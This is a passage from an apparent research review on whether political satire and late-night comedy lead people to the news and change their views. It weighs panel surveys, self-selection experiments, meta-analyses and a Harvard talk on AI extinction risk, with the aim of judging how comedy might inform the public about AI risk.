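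Young people who turned to late-night comedy for political information watched more network news than those who didn't, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside Jokes*, which cites Dannagal Young and Russell Tisinger's reanalysis of Pew survey data. This contradicted some commentators' fear in the early 2000s that young people were abandoning the news for late-night jokes. One possible reason for the finding is that viewers need some background to get the jokes. If so, the news may be leading people to the comedy, and satirical news attracts fewer uninformed people than a celebrity programme does.

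Lauren Feldman and Young (2008) used a survey that questioned new people throughout the 2004 US presidential primaries. According to Myers and Hmielowski, viewers of *The Daily Show* paid more attention than non-viewers to campaign coverage on network and cable news, and comedy viewers' attention to the news rose as the primaries went on. But because the later respondents were different people, some may have become interested in the election first and started watching political comedy as a result.

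Michael Xenos and Amy Becker (2009) avoided that problem by running an experiment. They showed students a clip from *The Daily Show* and then let them browse a news website. Students who saw a comedy clip on a subject, such as the Iraq War, were more likely to choose a news story about it, particularly if they were not very interested in politics. They also seemed to spend longer on the site, although the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

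This is the best evidence that satire acts as a gateway to the news, and it concerns people who do not follow the news. But the students had news one click away and nothing else to do. At home, a viewer has to look for a report the next day, when she could watch something more entertaining instead.

The hypothesis also assumes that comedy makes ordinary news easier to absorb. Rogovich tested this in a 2015 student thesis by giving American adults a series of news items, with or without a segment from *The Daily Show*. The expected differences in what they learned were not statistically significant. A null result from one thesis is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the assumption.

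### Asking the same people three times

If a single survey shows that comedy viewers watch more news, there are at least three possible reasons. Comedy may lead people to the news, the news may lead people to comedy, or an interest in politics may lead them to both. Researchers can begin to separate these with a panel survey, in which they question the same people repeatedly.

If comedy leads people to news, then of two people who watched CNN equally often in July, the one who also watched *The Daily Show* should be watching more CNN by September. A lifelong interest in politics is a less likely explanation for the difference, because it would already have affected how much CNN they watched in July. The method is weaker than a randomised experiment, since something else could have changed what comedy viewers watched over the summer. Its advantage is that people choose their own programmes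 at home.

Myers and Hmielowski surveyed a panel of people in July, September and late October during the 2016 presidential election. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (every day), people rated how often they watched each of three satirical programmes, hosted by Stephen Colbert, Trevor Noah and John Oliver, and the main evening programmes on three cable news channels. The table shows how much higher or lower someone's news viewing was for each extra point of satire viewing, after adjustment for age, education, party, interest in politics and other differences.

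| Channel | Same survey (July, September, October) | Satire in July, news in September | Satire in September, news in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | +0.27, +0.30, +0.16 | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.12 |
| MSNBC | +0.46, +0.37, +0.43 | −0.08 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Fox News | +0.36, +0.38, +0.28 | −0.09 | −0.04 (could be chance) |

Within each survey, satire viewers watched more of every channel, even the conservative Fox News. The differences were small but consistent, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 SD. But satire viewing in one survey never predicted a significant increase in news viewing by the next, and in three of the six comparisons it predicted a slight decrease. The decreases were all smaller than 0.1 SD, so they are weak evidence that comedy drives people away from the news. Baum's reasoning could explain them, though, because people who spend an hour watching Oliver have an hour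 less for CNN.

Myers and Hmielowski did find one indirect route from satire to news viewing. People who watched more satire in July felt warmer towards Hillary Clinton in September, by about five points out of 100 for each extra point of viewing. Those who felt warmer towards her then watched slightly more CNN and MSNBC in October. Through this route, going from never watching satire to watching it every day would raise CNN viewing by only about 0.06 points on the six-point scale. They found no effect through knowledge of the candidates or interest in politics, the routes that the gateway hypothesis proposes. The one route they found depends on liking a candidate, which AI risk does not have.

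They had presented an earlier version of the work at a conference under the more hopeful title *Laugh till I Seek* (2019). The final title fits the results better, but the study has several weaknesses. Partly because of a recruitment error, only 701 of the original 3,557 people remained in the analysis. They were 57 years old on average, and most hardly ever watched satire. It was also an election year, when the news is hard to avoid, and the researchers measured cable news rather than newspapers or websites. (They also checked local television news, and satire viewing had no connection with it.)

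Two further problems matter more for uninformed audiences. The figures are averages for everyone in the panel, so they could hide an effect among people with little interest in politics, and Xenos and Becker saw the clearest effect among students of that kind. The survey could also detect only changes over about three months, when news habits barely changed. Someone who started following the news because of Jon Stewart in 2004 would appear in July 2016 as a person who watches both satire and news.

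Even so, the results are precise enough to rule out a large effect in this group. The July-to-September figure for CNN is compatible with a true increase of at most about 0.12 points, less than half the difference within either survey. Most of the link between satire and news within a single survey must therefore have another cause or have formed long before the panel began.

### Clips on a phone

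Someone who watched Oliver on television in 2016 had to change the channel to find the news. On YouTube or TikTok, a news report could be the next video, so brief curiosity might be enough to make someone tap on it. This setting is closer to Xenos and Becker's experiment than to the panel.

Satirical news would have little time to reach people who do not follow the news. Most political content that people see on their phones lasts only a few seconds and comes from sources other than traditional news media, according to PsyPost's *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief fleeting bursts*. A clip of that length could mention that AI executives want a slowdown but could hardly explain why. Researchers also disagree about whether coming across politics online by chance leads uninterested people to look at more of it. *How Humorous Posts Influence Engagement With Political Posts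 on Social Media* cites work on both sides and notes that these people often see political posts among funny ones. Humour could hold their attention, but the funny posts also compete with the political ones.

The evidence supports only a modest version of the gateway hypothesis. A comedy segment can make people curious enough to read a related story if it is in front of them, and this may work best on those who don't care much about politics. There is little evidence that comedy gives people a lasting habit of following the news. Comedy writers who want to inform people who don't follow the news about AI risk should therefore explain it in the show, because most of the audience probably won't look it up afterwards.

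## How does choosing what to watch change the effect?

Satire viewers in Myers and Hmielowski's panel watched more cable news than other people, but satire was probably not the main reason, since they had chosen to watch both. This kind of audience selection misleads researchers in two ways.

Choosing what to watch distorts surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers. In an invented example, 60 per cent of a comedy show's viewers worry about losing control of AI, compared with 45 per cent of everyone else. The show may have caused the gap, but if it appeals to young people who read about technology, there would be a gap even if the host had never mentioned AI. Surveys of science fiction fans and readers of climate fiction have the same weakness.

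Forced-exposure experiments avoid this problem, but they include people who would never have picked the show, so the result is an average over two kinds of people:

average effect = (share who would choose the show × effect on them) + (share who would not × effect on them)

When the show airs, only the first half of this sum happens, because the people in the second half are watching something else.

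### Two invented comedy specials

Suppose 10 per cent of the public would choose to watch a comedy special about AI risk. They follow the news and have heard most of its points before, so it raises their concern by only 0.1 SD. It would raise everyone else's by 0.4 SD. A researcher who shows it to a random sample of the public will find an effect of

(0.10 × 0.1) + (0.90 × 0.4) = 0.37 SD

which is enough to raise agreement with a statement from 50 to about 64 per cent. But when the special is broadcast, it moves the public by 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 SD, which pollsters would never notice.

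The two effects could also be reversed. The people who choose a second special might love the host and listen closely, while the rest of the public would find him tiresome.

| | Effect on the 10% who would choose it | Effect on the other 90% | Effect in a forced-exposure experiment | Effect of a broadcast on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First special | 0.1 SD | 0.4 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.01 SD |
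| Second special | 0.4 SD | 0.1 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.04 SD |

The first special does almost three times as well as the second in the experiment, but the second does four times as much good when broadcast, not counting people who hear about the shows second-hand. A campaign group that tested both on random samples and funded the one that scored higher would therefore choose the special that does less good on air.

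### Letting some people choose

To find out which special a real programme resembles, researchers need to measure the two effects separately. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed doing this by adding a third group to the usual two. One group has to see the message, a control group doesn't see it, and the third group chooses whether to see it.

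Because chance decides who goes into which group, all three should contain about the same share of people who would choose the message. The only difference between the third group and the control group is that the choosers in the third group saw it. Therefore

effect on choosers = (average in the choice group − average in the control group) ÷ share who chose the message

The effect on everyone else is the difference between the forced group and the choice group, divided by the share who declined.

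Gaines and Kuklinski tried this on political attack advertisements. A software guide, *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, works through some of their data, including Democrats' ratings of the Republican candidate John McCain out of 100. The control group gave him 30.6 on average. The choice group, in which 41 per cent chose the advertisements, gave him about 26.5. The effect on Democrats who chose the advertisements was therefore (26.5 − 30.6) ÷ 0.41, or about −10 points. The effect on Democrats who preferred not to see them was about +1 point.

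Within the choice group, people who picked the advertisements attacking McCain rated him 2.3 points higher than people who didn't. A survey comparing these two sets of people would have given the false impression that the attacks helped him.

But all these figures could be due to chance. Only 233 Democrats took part, and the true effect on choosers could be anywhere from about −29 to +9. Dividing by the share who chose also magnifies any random error, so experiments of this kind need many participants.

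In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, Arceneaux and Johnson (2012) studied partisan cable news and made the choice of what to watch more like it is at home. Some participants had to watch a particular programme, while others got a remote control and could flip between the same programmes, including entertainment. In another version, Arceneaux and Johnson asked participants what they would prefer to watch before assigning them a programme.

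Arceneaux and Johnson argue that even a little choice weakens the effect of partisan news, for two reasons. The first is that the audience is small, which dilutes the effect. In a week of January 2012, the four leading partisan programmes had at most about 7.5 million viewers a day between them, in a country where 130 million people vote in national elections. The second is that people who seek out news have firmer opinions and more arguments ready, so partisan news should move them less than it would move people who prefer entertainment. If they are right, partisan news resembles the first special.

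### Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network

The largest of these experiments, *Persuading the Enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019), tested that prediction by giving 7,298 American adults an article to read from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that Fox's opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC's supported it. The Food Network article was about grocery shopping.

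Everyone first said which source they would choose. After some unrelated questions, a computer assigned half of them an article and let the other half pick one. Everyone then answered ten questions about marijuana, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Among people who picked their own article, Fox readers scored 0.16 higher than MSNBC readers, or 0.72 SD. When the computer chose the article, the difference between reading Fox and reading MSNBC was only 0.04 among people who preferred the Food Network, or about 0.2 SD. Most of the first gap must have existed before anyone read anything, so that comparison alone would overstate how persuasive the two channels were.

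The prediction that entertainment fans are easier to persuade got only weak support. The effect on people who preferred Fox was 0.035, almost the same as on entertainment fans. The effect on people who preferred MSNBC was smaller and could have been chance. The Fox result also fits poorly with Arceneaux and Johnson's expectation that opposing news would make people hold their views more firmly, because Fox fans gave more liberal answers after reading MSNBC than after reading Fox.

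These effects are the difference between reading one article and reading its opposite, so either article would probably have had a smaller effect compared with reading nothing. People also answered the questions straight after a single reading.

The share of people who chose entertainment is less realistic. It was 30 per cent overall and 42 per cent among people who supported neither party, but participants had only one entertainment option, compared with thousands at home. When the researchers tried offering several, so many people chose entertainment that the experiment would have needed a far larger and more expensive sample.

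Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, points out that the alternative researchers offer can affect a study's conclusions as well as its numbers. If they make the alternative more attractive, some mildly interested people switch from the group of choosers to the group of avoiders, which changes the estimated effects on both groups. In some cases, this could reverse which group shows the larger effect.

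He therefore measured willingness to watch in money. In September 2025 he asked 883 Americans the lowest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement. Each answer was compared with a randomly drawn payment, nearly always a dollar, and only people who had asked for less than that took part, so nobody gained by exaggerating. They watched an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or one about texting while driving.

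On average, the gun-control advertisement had no clear effect. But it led the third of people who were most willing to watch to rank gun laws 0.33 places higher among five political issues (0.28 SD), with no clear effect on the others. This matches the pattern of the second special, in which the message works best on its natural audience. The advertisement against gun control reduced support for gun control by about a quarter of an SD, and this effect varied little with willingness to watch.

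The first result is fragile because the true effect on the most willing third could be close to zero, and Srinivasan looked at several groups and outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. His participants were also online survey workers who named a price for watching an advertisement without knowing its subject.

The experiments therefore give conflicting results on whether choosers or avoiders are easier to persuade, and none of them tested comedy or AI. Fans of a political comedian may be harder to persuade because they have already heard the warnings about AI, or easier because they trust the comedian and get the jokes. The evidence for dilution is much stronger, because dilution depends only on people being free to watch something else. A forced-exposure experiment can still show whether a comedy sketch persuades anyone, but its result should not be scaled up to the whole US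 population.

### When there was nothing else on

American television once gave viewers little choice. For decades the networks all showed the news around dinner time, and most viewers first decided to watch television and then picked the least objectionable programme. In one study from the early 1970s, 40 per cent of people said they watched programmes because the set was already on that channel or because someone else wanted to see them. The three network newscasts together once drew almost 90 per cent of the television audience. Many of these viewers had little interest in politics but learned something about it anyway.

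Cable television and the internet let people who preferred entertainment avoid the news. Prior argues in *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) that this explains why Americans' average knowledge of politics hardly changed even though the amount of available information grew enormously. People who liked news learned more, but people who liked entertainment learned less.

To test this, he questioned 1,650 people from his soft news survey again a year later, in April 2003. They had ranked their favourite kinds of television from a list of ten that included sitcoms, sports and news. Only 5 per cent put news first. Half neither ranked news in their top four nor said they disliked it.

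In 2003, among people with both cable and home internet, those who liked news best scored about 27 per cent higher on political knowledge than those who disliked it, or about two more correct answers out of 15. This comparison adjusts for education, income and what people had known in 2002. Among people with neither cable nor internet, liking news made almost no difference. The gap between the most and least educated people was only about 9 per cent, so in homes with plenty of choice, liking news made more difference than education.

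Voting followed the same pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, the chance of voting was about 82 per cent for those with cable and internet and about 65 per cent for those without. Among people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance was about 64 per cent with cable and internet and about 69 per cent without.

Prior could not assign cable subscriptions at random, so people with and without them may have differed in other ways. But he found similar gaps between cable viewers in national surveys from 1996 and 2000. In those surveys, internet access did not widen the gap in knowledge, but it mostly did widen the gap in voting.

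His data are more than twenty years old, and viewers have more choice now. If the pattern also holds for AI, more coverage of AI risk will mainly inform people who already follow the subject, because others can easily watch something else. That makes comedy a more attractive way to reach those other people, but only if they watch it.

### Who watches satirical news?

Recent data on who watches late-night comedy are poor. For *Is Comedy Central Replacing CNN?*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Benson (2022) surveyed American adults on a website where people do small paid tasks. Frequent viewers of late-night comedy were more interested in politics than other respondents, and tended to be younger and to lean towards the Democrats. She also broke the audience down by gender, race and political knowledge, but not by education, which is an important gap.

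People who do paid tasks online differ from the general public, so her figures are a rough guide at best. But they agree with the older surveys in which comedy viewers also watched more news, and neither suggests that comedy viewers avoid public affairs.

Judging by the polls, young people and liberals are also less likely than others to be new to AI risk. The estimate of 1.7 million newcomers for a sketch on *Saturday Night Live* assumed that its viewers resembled the public, so the number would probably be lower for a satirical news audience of the same size.

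The effect could still be substantial, because people who are interested in politics aren't necessarily interested in AI. Someone who watches *The Daily Show* for the jokes about Trump may follow politics closely and have no idea why an AI company would be afraid of its own product. A comedy show that occasionally mentions AI should therefore have more viewers who know little about it than a film like *Artificial*, whose audience has to buy a ticket to a story about OpenAI.

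Benson's thesis also shows how easily the effect of comedy on its viewers can be confused with the question of who watches it. In an experiment, she assigned some people to watch a late-night interview with Senator Cory Booker, which improved their recall of information and made him seem warmer and more likeable. This suggests that late-night comedy can inform people who see it, but her survey suggests that many of its viewers were already interested in politics.

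### Do feeds bring back the accidental viewer?

A clip on social media can reach someone who would never choose the programme it came from, because a friend may share it or the platform's software may show it to her. A feed is like scheduled television in that the viewer doesn't choose what comes next.

But the old schedule worked because viewers had nothing better to watch. A feed offers endless alternatives, and viewers can reach the next one with a swipe. The software also adjusts to each person's tastes, so someone who skips political clips will probably get fewer of them. Feeds may therefore increase the number of people who see the first second of a joke about AI much more than the number who hear the end of it.

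Even so, a small share of a large group can count for a lot. Suppose a clip from the first invented special appears in the feeds of a third of the people who would never have chosen the special. One in ten of them watches to the end, and it affects them as much as the whole special would. The effect on the public is

0.90 × ⅓ × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012 SD

This is still tiny, but slightly more than the broadcast achieved. The calculation probably overstates the clip's effect, because the clip is shorter than the special, and the people who keep watching may already have been half interested. Without evidence on who watches such clips to the end, we can't say whether feeds add this much.

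Some viewers still come across things by accident in ordinary programmes. Prior suggested that political advertisements were the best remaining way to reach people who avoid the news, because they interrupt entertainment those people have chosen. Arceneaux and Johnson mention televisions in dentists' waiting rooms and airports, where nobody has the remote control. Habit can have a similar effect, because people tend to stay on the same channel. Kim and Patterson (2024), in *The American Viewer*, used this tendency to estimate the political effect of *The Apprentice*, the reality show Trump used to host. They found that the show had raised his vote in the Republican primaries, but no evidence that it did so in the general election.

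A sketch on *Saturday Night Live*, like an advertisement, can reach people who didn't choose to watch it. A viewer who tuned in for Druski or the musical guest might sit through three minutes about AI to see what comes next. Comedy writers who want to reach people who know little about AI would probably do better with one sketch in a general comedy programme than with a whole programme about AI.

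### A talk about human extinction at Harvard

The closest study on AI itself is of a public talk rather than comedy, and it shows the other extreme, where the audience chooses the subject. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book argues that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

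*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people attended the event and 89 of them answered a questionnaire both before and after it. The questionnaire asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

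The two headline figures make the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges rather than giving exact numbers, and the figures are the midpoints of the median range, which moved up one step from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

The 50 per cent they started with is more revealing. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, without the assumption about companies, gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the Harvard respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did. Some of the difference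 may be due to the passage of time, but people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are not typical.

They also described themselves as well informed. Nearly half said they had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments, or called themselves experts. Only one person had heard nothing at all. The table covers everyone else.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
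|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less about the subject changed their views more, as Arceneaux and Johnson would expect. The apparent fall among experts means very little, since it comes from two people. The evidence on newcomers is not much stronger, because 60 per cent of 15 is nine people. The newcomers' starting estimates were about as high as everyone else's, so the talk may have given arguments to people who were already worried. Their confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group.

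The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote it. Half the audience is missing from the results. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the average change is too high. The answers were anonymous, but people who had just listened to the speaker for an hour may still have felt some pressure to agree with him.

The table may also make newcomers look more persuadable than they were, because the question about earlier knowledge appeared only in the second questionnaire. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have decided afterwards that she had known only "a little" before. The study also can't show whether people still believed the talk a week later, because they filled in that questionnaire before going home.

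## How can a joke change what someone believes?

Nate Soares had 13 minutes at Harvard to argue that AI could wipe out humanity, while a late-night host has about ten seconds. The host might tell a joke like this invented one: "The head of an AI company said today that his new product could kill everyone on Earth. It comes out on Thursday, and the first month is free."

The joke implies that the executive should not be selling the product if he believes his own warning, and should not be giving the warning if he doesn't. Either way, the public has a reason to want someone else to check his work. Whether a viewer accepts this argument depends on several reactions within a few seconds, some of which work against each other.

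### What happens when the viewer laughs

Suppose the viewer has no interest in AI and would have looked at her phone during a news report about it. She listens to the joke because it is strange to hear about a free trial right after the death of everyone on Earth. Laughing also makes her like the host a little more, and people are usually more willing to accept a point from someone they like.

The host never states his conclusion, so she has to work out what is wrong with the free trial. That takes effort, and the next joke comes soon after, so she has little attention left for objections she might otherwise raise, such as that executives exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to impress investors. Psychologists call this the resource-allocation principle.

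But the joke also invites message discounting. Comedians exaggerate for a living, so the viewer may assume that the host is exaggerating too and never consider whether the argument is right.

Droog and Burgers (2024) point out in *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* that both explanations predict a viewer will raise few objections. She may be too busy to argue, or she may see nothing worth arguing with. A researcher who finds very few objections therefore can't tell whether the joke persuaded anyone.

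Some jokes may even make people object more. Boukes and colleagues (2015) found in *At Odds* that young adults in particular were more absorbed in satirical items than in regular news. Absorbed viewers raised fewer objections and thought worse of the satire's target. However, according to Droog and Burgers' summary, viewers who found the satire funnier took it less seriously and argued against it more.

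### Does a joke work better after a delay?

Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne tested several of these ideas together in *All Joking Aside* (2007). They measured the attitudes of 204 people before and after a message about a social issue, and again after a delay. They expected humour to make people like the speaker, follow the message closely and raise fewer objections, but also discount what they had heard. The results broadly matched these predictions.

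Other researchers have reused their questions about discounting. In Droog and Burgers' version, people rate how much they agree that the host was just joking, that he meant more to entertain than to persuade, and that the message would be easy to dismiss as a joke. They also rate whether he was serious about advancing his views, and agreement with that counts as less discounting.

A weakness of these questions is that a viewer could truthfully agree that our host was joking and still think he had a good point. *The Effects of Humor in the Media* (Miczo and Zhao, 2026), a review of 47 experiments, classifies them as a measure of whether people recognise humour. High scores for discounting may therefore partly reflect that viewers noticed they were watching a comedy.

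Nabi and her colleagues also found some evidence of a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes persuasive only after a delay. This could happen if people forget that a claim came from a joke before they forget the claim itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the argument about the executive would raise viewers' concern by 0.3 SD, but discounting it as a joke lowers that by 0.2. At first, their concern rises by only 0.1 SD. A month later, they remember the argument less well, so it would raise concern by only 0.2 SD, but few remember that it came from a joke, so discounting lowers that by only 0.05. Their concern is now 0.15 SD above where it started. The effect of a serious report with the same argument would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.2 SD, still more than the joke's.

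The evidence for a sleeper effect is weak, because it comes from one experiment with about 200 people, and the researchers made only a cautious claim. Experiments that question people just once, straight after the message, cannot detect it. A sleeper effect would also not always be welcome. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) suggests that people who remember a comedian's remark but forget who made it may later assume that it was true. For example, someone who heard a comedian say that a company is about to release a machine that kills everyone might later half remember the claim as fact.

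### Effects that cancel out

Droog and Burgers looked directly for humour's opposing effects. In six experiments, 3,139 American adults read short, made-up transcripts of news programmes, some satirical and some ordinary. The first three experiments covered climate change, student debt and Brexit. All the transcripts on a subject expressed the same opinion, but only some included a joke. One compared student debt to herpes, because almost everybody has it, it never goes away and eventually you have to tell your partner. The version without the joke warned that many people would still be repaying their loans in middle age.

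The jokes increased agreement with the host's opinion by amusing readers and making them less angry, but they also reduced it by making readers discount the message more and worry less. Because these effects opposed each other, readers' average opinion would show little of what the jokes had done.

The part about worry is a problem for comedy about AI risk, because a viewer who laughs at the free trial may feel better about the executive's warning when the host wanted her to feel worse. Feelings may also do more to change opinions than the effort of understanding a joke does. *Cognitive, emotional and excitative responses to satirical news* describes a laboratory experiment in which people watched either three satirical or three regular news videos on the same topics. The satire affected both how people thought and how they felt, but it influenced their opinions mainly through positive emotions.

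Evidence about these routes is weaker than evidence about a joke's overall effect. Droog and Burgers could randomly assign who read a joke but not who felt worried, so some people may have been more worried because they already agreed with the host.

The participants did not easily dismiss the transcripts. Their average discounting scores in the first three experiments were between 2.6 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, though these averages include the unfunny versions. They also read alone, without a studio audience to remind them that the material was meant to be funny, so discounting could well be higher when people watch a real show.

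### What the pooled studies found

The meta-analysis *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 89 studies of humour and persuasion from several fields, so that no single odd experiment would count for too much. Droog and Burgers used it to decide how small an effect their own experiments should be able to detect. The figure they took from it is equivalent to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, enough to raise agreement with a statement from 50 to about 62 per cent. This figure is for humour in general, and changing people's minds about AI may be harder.

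Satirical news is closer to the kind of comedy that covers AI. In *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion*, Burgers and Brugman (2022) combined 70 studies of it, with 22,969 participants. They found that people learned more from satirical news than from messages with no information or irrelevant information, but not more than from regular news with similar content. People enjoyed satirical news more than regular news and were more likely to discount it. They found only limited evidence that satire changed people's opinions overall.

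The more useful comparison depends on what the viewer would otherwise have done. If she would have watched the news, she learns no more by watching a comedian instead. If she avoids the news, she would probably have learned nothing about the subject that evening, so the comparison with irrelevant messages is closer to her situation. This is the best argument in the meta-analysis for using comedy to inform people about AI, but it applies only to knowledge, not to opinions.

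Satire was more persuasive in some circumstances than in others:

| More persuasive | Less persuasive |
|---|---|
| Among Republicans | Among other voters |
| Among students | Among the general population |
| On television | Online or in print |
| When it targeted people or organisations | When it had other targets |

Many laboratory studies rely on students, so the result for students is a reason for caution about those studies. The result for Republicans is harder to interpret because American satirical news tends to lean left. Other voters may already have agreed with much of it, leaving them less room to change their views.

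For AI, the most relevant difference is in whom or what the joke targets. The joke about the free trial seems more likely to lower viewers' opinion of the executive than to convince them that his product is dangerous. The same is probably true of most AI comedies from 2025 and 2026, which also mocked executives.

Newer work has not found a stronger general effect. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023) combined 33 studies of political satire, with 7,469 participants, to compare light-hearted satire with harsher kinds, and did not find that satire had a general advantage in persuading people. Such an average mixes good jokes with bad ones, and researchers have done little to separate them. In 26 of the 47 experiments that Miczo and Zhao reviewed, researchers only compared something funny with something that was not.

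### What did viewers think Stephen Colbert meant?

People who know they are watching satire can still disagree about its target. On *The Colbert Report*, Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator and rarely broke character. LaMarre and colleagues showed 332 students at an American university a three-minute clip of him interviewing Amy Goodman, a left-wing broadcaster. In the clip, he introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and insists that conservatives are right and liberals are wrong.

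More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert was only pretending to joke and meant what he said about liberals, while more liberal students were more likely to think he wasn't serious. After adjustment for other differences, a very conservative student would typically rate Colbert about 0.7 points more conservative on a five-point scale than a very liberal student would. Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny.

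Some journalists took this to mean that conservatives were too dim to recognise satire. LaMarre rejected that interpretation in an interview with WNYC Studios. She said conservatives knew Colbert was parodying a conservative, but believed his real target was liberal thinking. Something similar happened with the 1970s sitcom *All in the Family*. Its main character, Archie Bunker, was supposed to be a ridiculous bigot, but viewers who shared his politics thought he expressed legitimate opinions.

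Students' politics accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how sincere they thought Colbert was, beyond what their other characteristics could explain. Because all the students saw the same clip, the study can't show whether he changed anyone's mind. They tended to share the opinion they attributed to him about letting journalists travel with American troops in Iraq. He may have influenced them, but they may also have assumed that a comedian they liked agreed with them.

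Jon Stewart is easier to interpret than a *South Park* character, because he comments on the news as himself and laughs at his own jokes. *South Park* has no host to explain its characters, so someone who already believes that data centres are needed to compete with China could easily think that the lying mayor in the November 2026 episode has a point.

### A viewer who doesn't know the background

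Miczo and Zhao divide a person's response to humour into four parts: recognising that something is a joke, understanding it, enjoying it and agreeing with it. Understanding depends heavily on knowledge that the listener shares with the teller. People can enjoy a joke they only partly understand, and can laugh at one without agreeing with it.

To understand the joke about the free trial as the host intends, the viewer has to know that AI executives really do give such warnings. If she doesn't, the warning sounds like part of the joke. Colbert's viewers could use their politics to decide what he meant, but opinions about AI risk do not divide as neatly between the parties. Viewers may instead rely on whatever they already believe about AI, as in these invented examples:

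| What the viewer already believes | What she might think the joke means |
|---|---|
| Executives have given serious warnings about AI | They are selling something that they think is dangerous |
| Warnings about AI are exaggerated | The warning is a sales trick |
| AI is like the machines in *The Terminator* | A killer robot goes on sale on Thursday |
| Nothing in particular | Technology bosses are ridiculous |

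All four viewers might laugh and give the joke the same score in a survey that measured only how funny they found it. Of the 47 experiments, 35 measured how funny or entertaining people found the material, but only one measured whether they understood the humour, and three measured whether they agreed with it.

Being specific seems to help. *Peeling The Onion* reports that readers of *The Onion* were better at recognising that an article mocked an individual when it named a real person, such as Jeff Bezos. A host who names the executive and plays a recording of his warning would leave viewers with less to guess.

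### Does humour help people who know little?

Someone who knows little about AI has more to learn from a joke about its risks and fewer objections ready, but she is also more likely to miss the point. To find out which matters more, researchers would need to give the same joke to people with different levels of knowledge and see whose understanding and opinions changed.

The closest thing to such a test is a side result of the Colbert study. Students who watched his show more often were less likely to think he meant what he said, as one would expect if experience helps people understand irony. But the study by LaMarre and colleagues included very few newcomers, because about 95 per cent of the students watched the show at least sometimes. A newcomer to the show might also have known a lot about the Iraq War.

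*Fighting lies with facts or humor* tested regular and satirical corrections on people who had seen false information. Overall, both were equally effective at reducing agreement with that information. The regular correction worked especially well on people who already agreed with what it said, whereas the satirical one worked about equally well on everyone. Satire may therefore be a good way to reach people who are not yet convinced. But this result is about what people already believed, not how much they knew. The satirical correction could also increase hostility between political camps among people who agreed with it.

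None of the four differences that Burgers and Brugman report is between well-informed and poorly informed people, or between interested and uninterested ones. Xenos and Becker did find a difference by political interest, but it was in which news stories students chose after watching comedy. In the *Onion* study, 69 per cent of readers said they came across satire at least several times a week, so, like Colbert's regular viewers, they had plenty of practice at working out what a satirist means.

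Researchers have therefore mostly not tested uninformed viewers. Our host could help such a viewer by playing the executive's real warning before making the joke. She would then know the warning was real, and could laugh at the free trial without assuming the host had made everything up. She still wouldn't know how the product might kill anyone, which would take him more than ten seconds to explain.

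## Has comedy changed views of science and technology?

Most experiments on comedy about science concern climate change. Climate change resembles AI risk in that experts warn of damage most people can't yet see, and powerful companies have money at stake. The main difference is that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree on the basic facts, whereas AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

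### One minute of Stewart or Colbert

*Climate as Comedy* (Brewer and McKnight, 2015) reports what seems to have been the first experiment on satirical news and climate change. In the spring of 2013, 424 American students, nearly all aged 18 to 24, each watched a video about a minute long, which a computer chose from a set of three. Two of the videos were about a physicist who had doubted earlier climate research, took money from oil billionaires to check it, and concluded that the planet was warming. Jon Stewart told the story with obvious sarcasm on *The Daily Show*, while Stephen Colbert told it in character, as a conservative shocked by the news. The third video, the control, was a clip from *Finding Bigfoot*.

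The students then rated how sure they were that global warming was happening, from 1 (extremely sure it wasn't) to 9 (extremely sure it was). The Bigfoot group averaged 6.32, the Stewart group 6.91 and the Colbert group 6.83. The effects were 0.30 standard deviations for Stewart and 0.26 for Colbert, which are small by convention but quite large for one minute of television.

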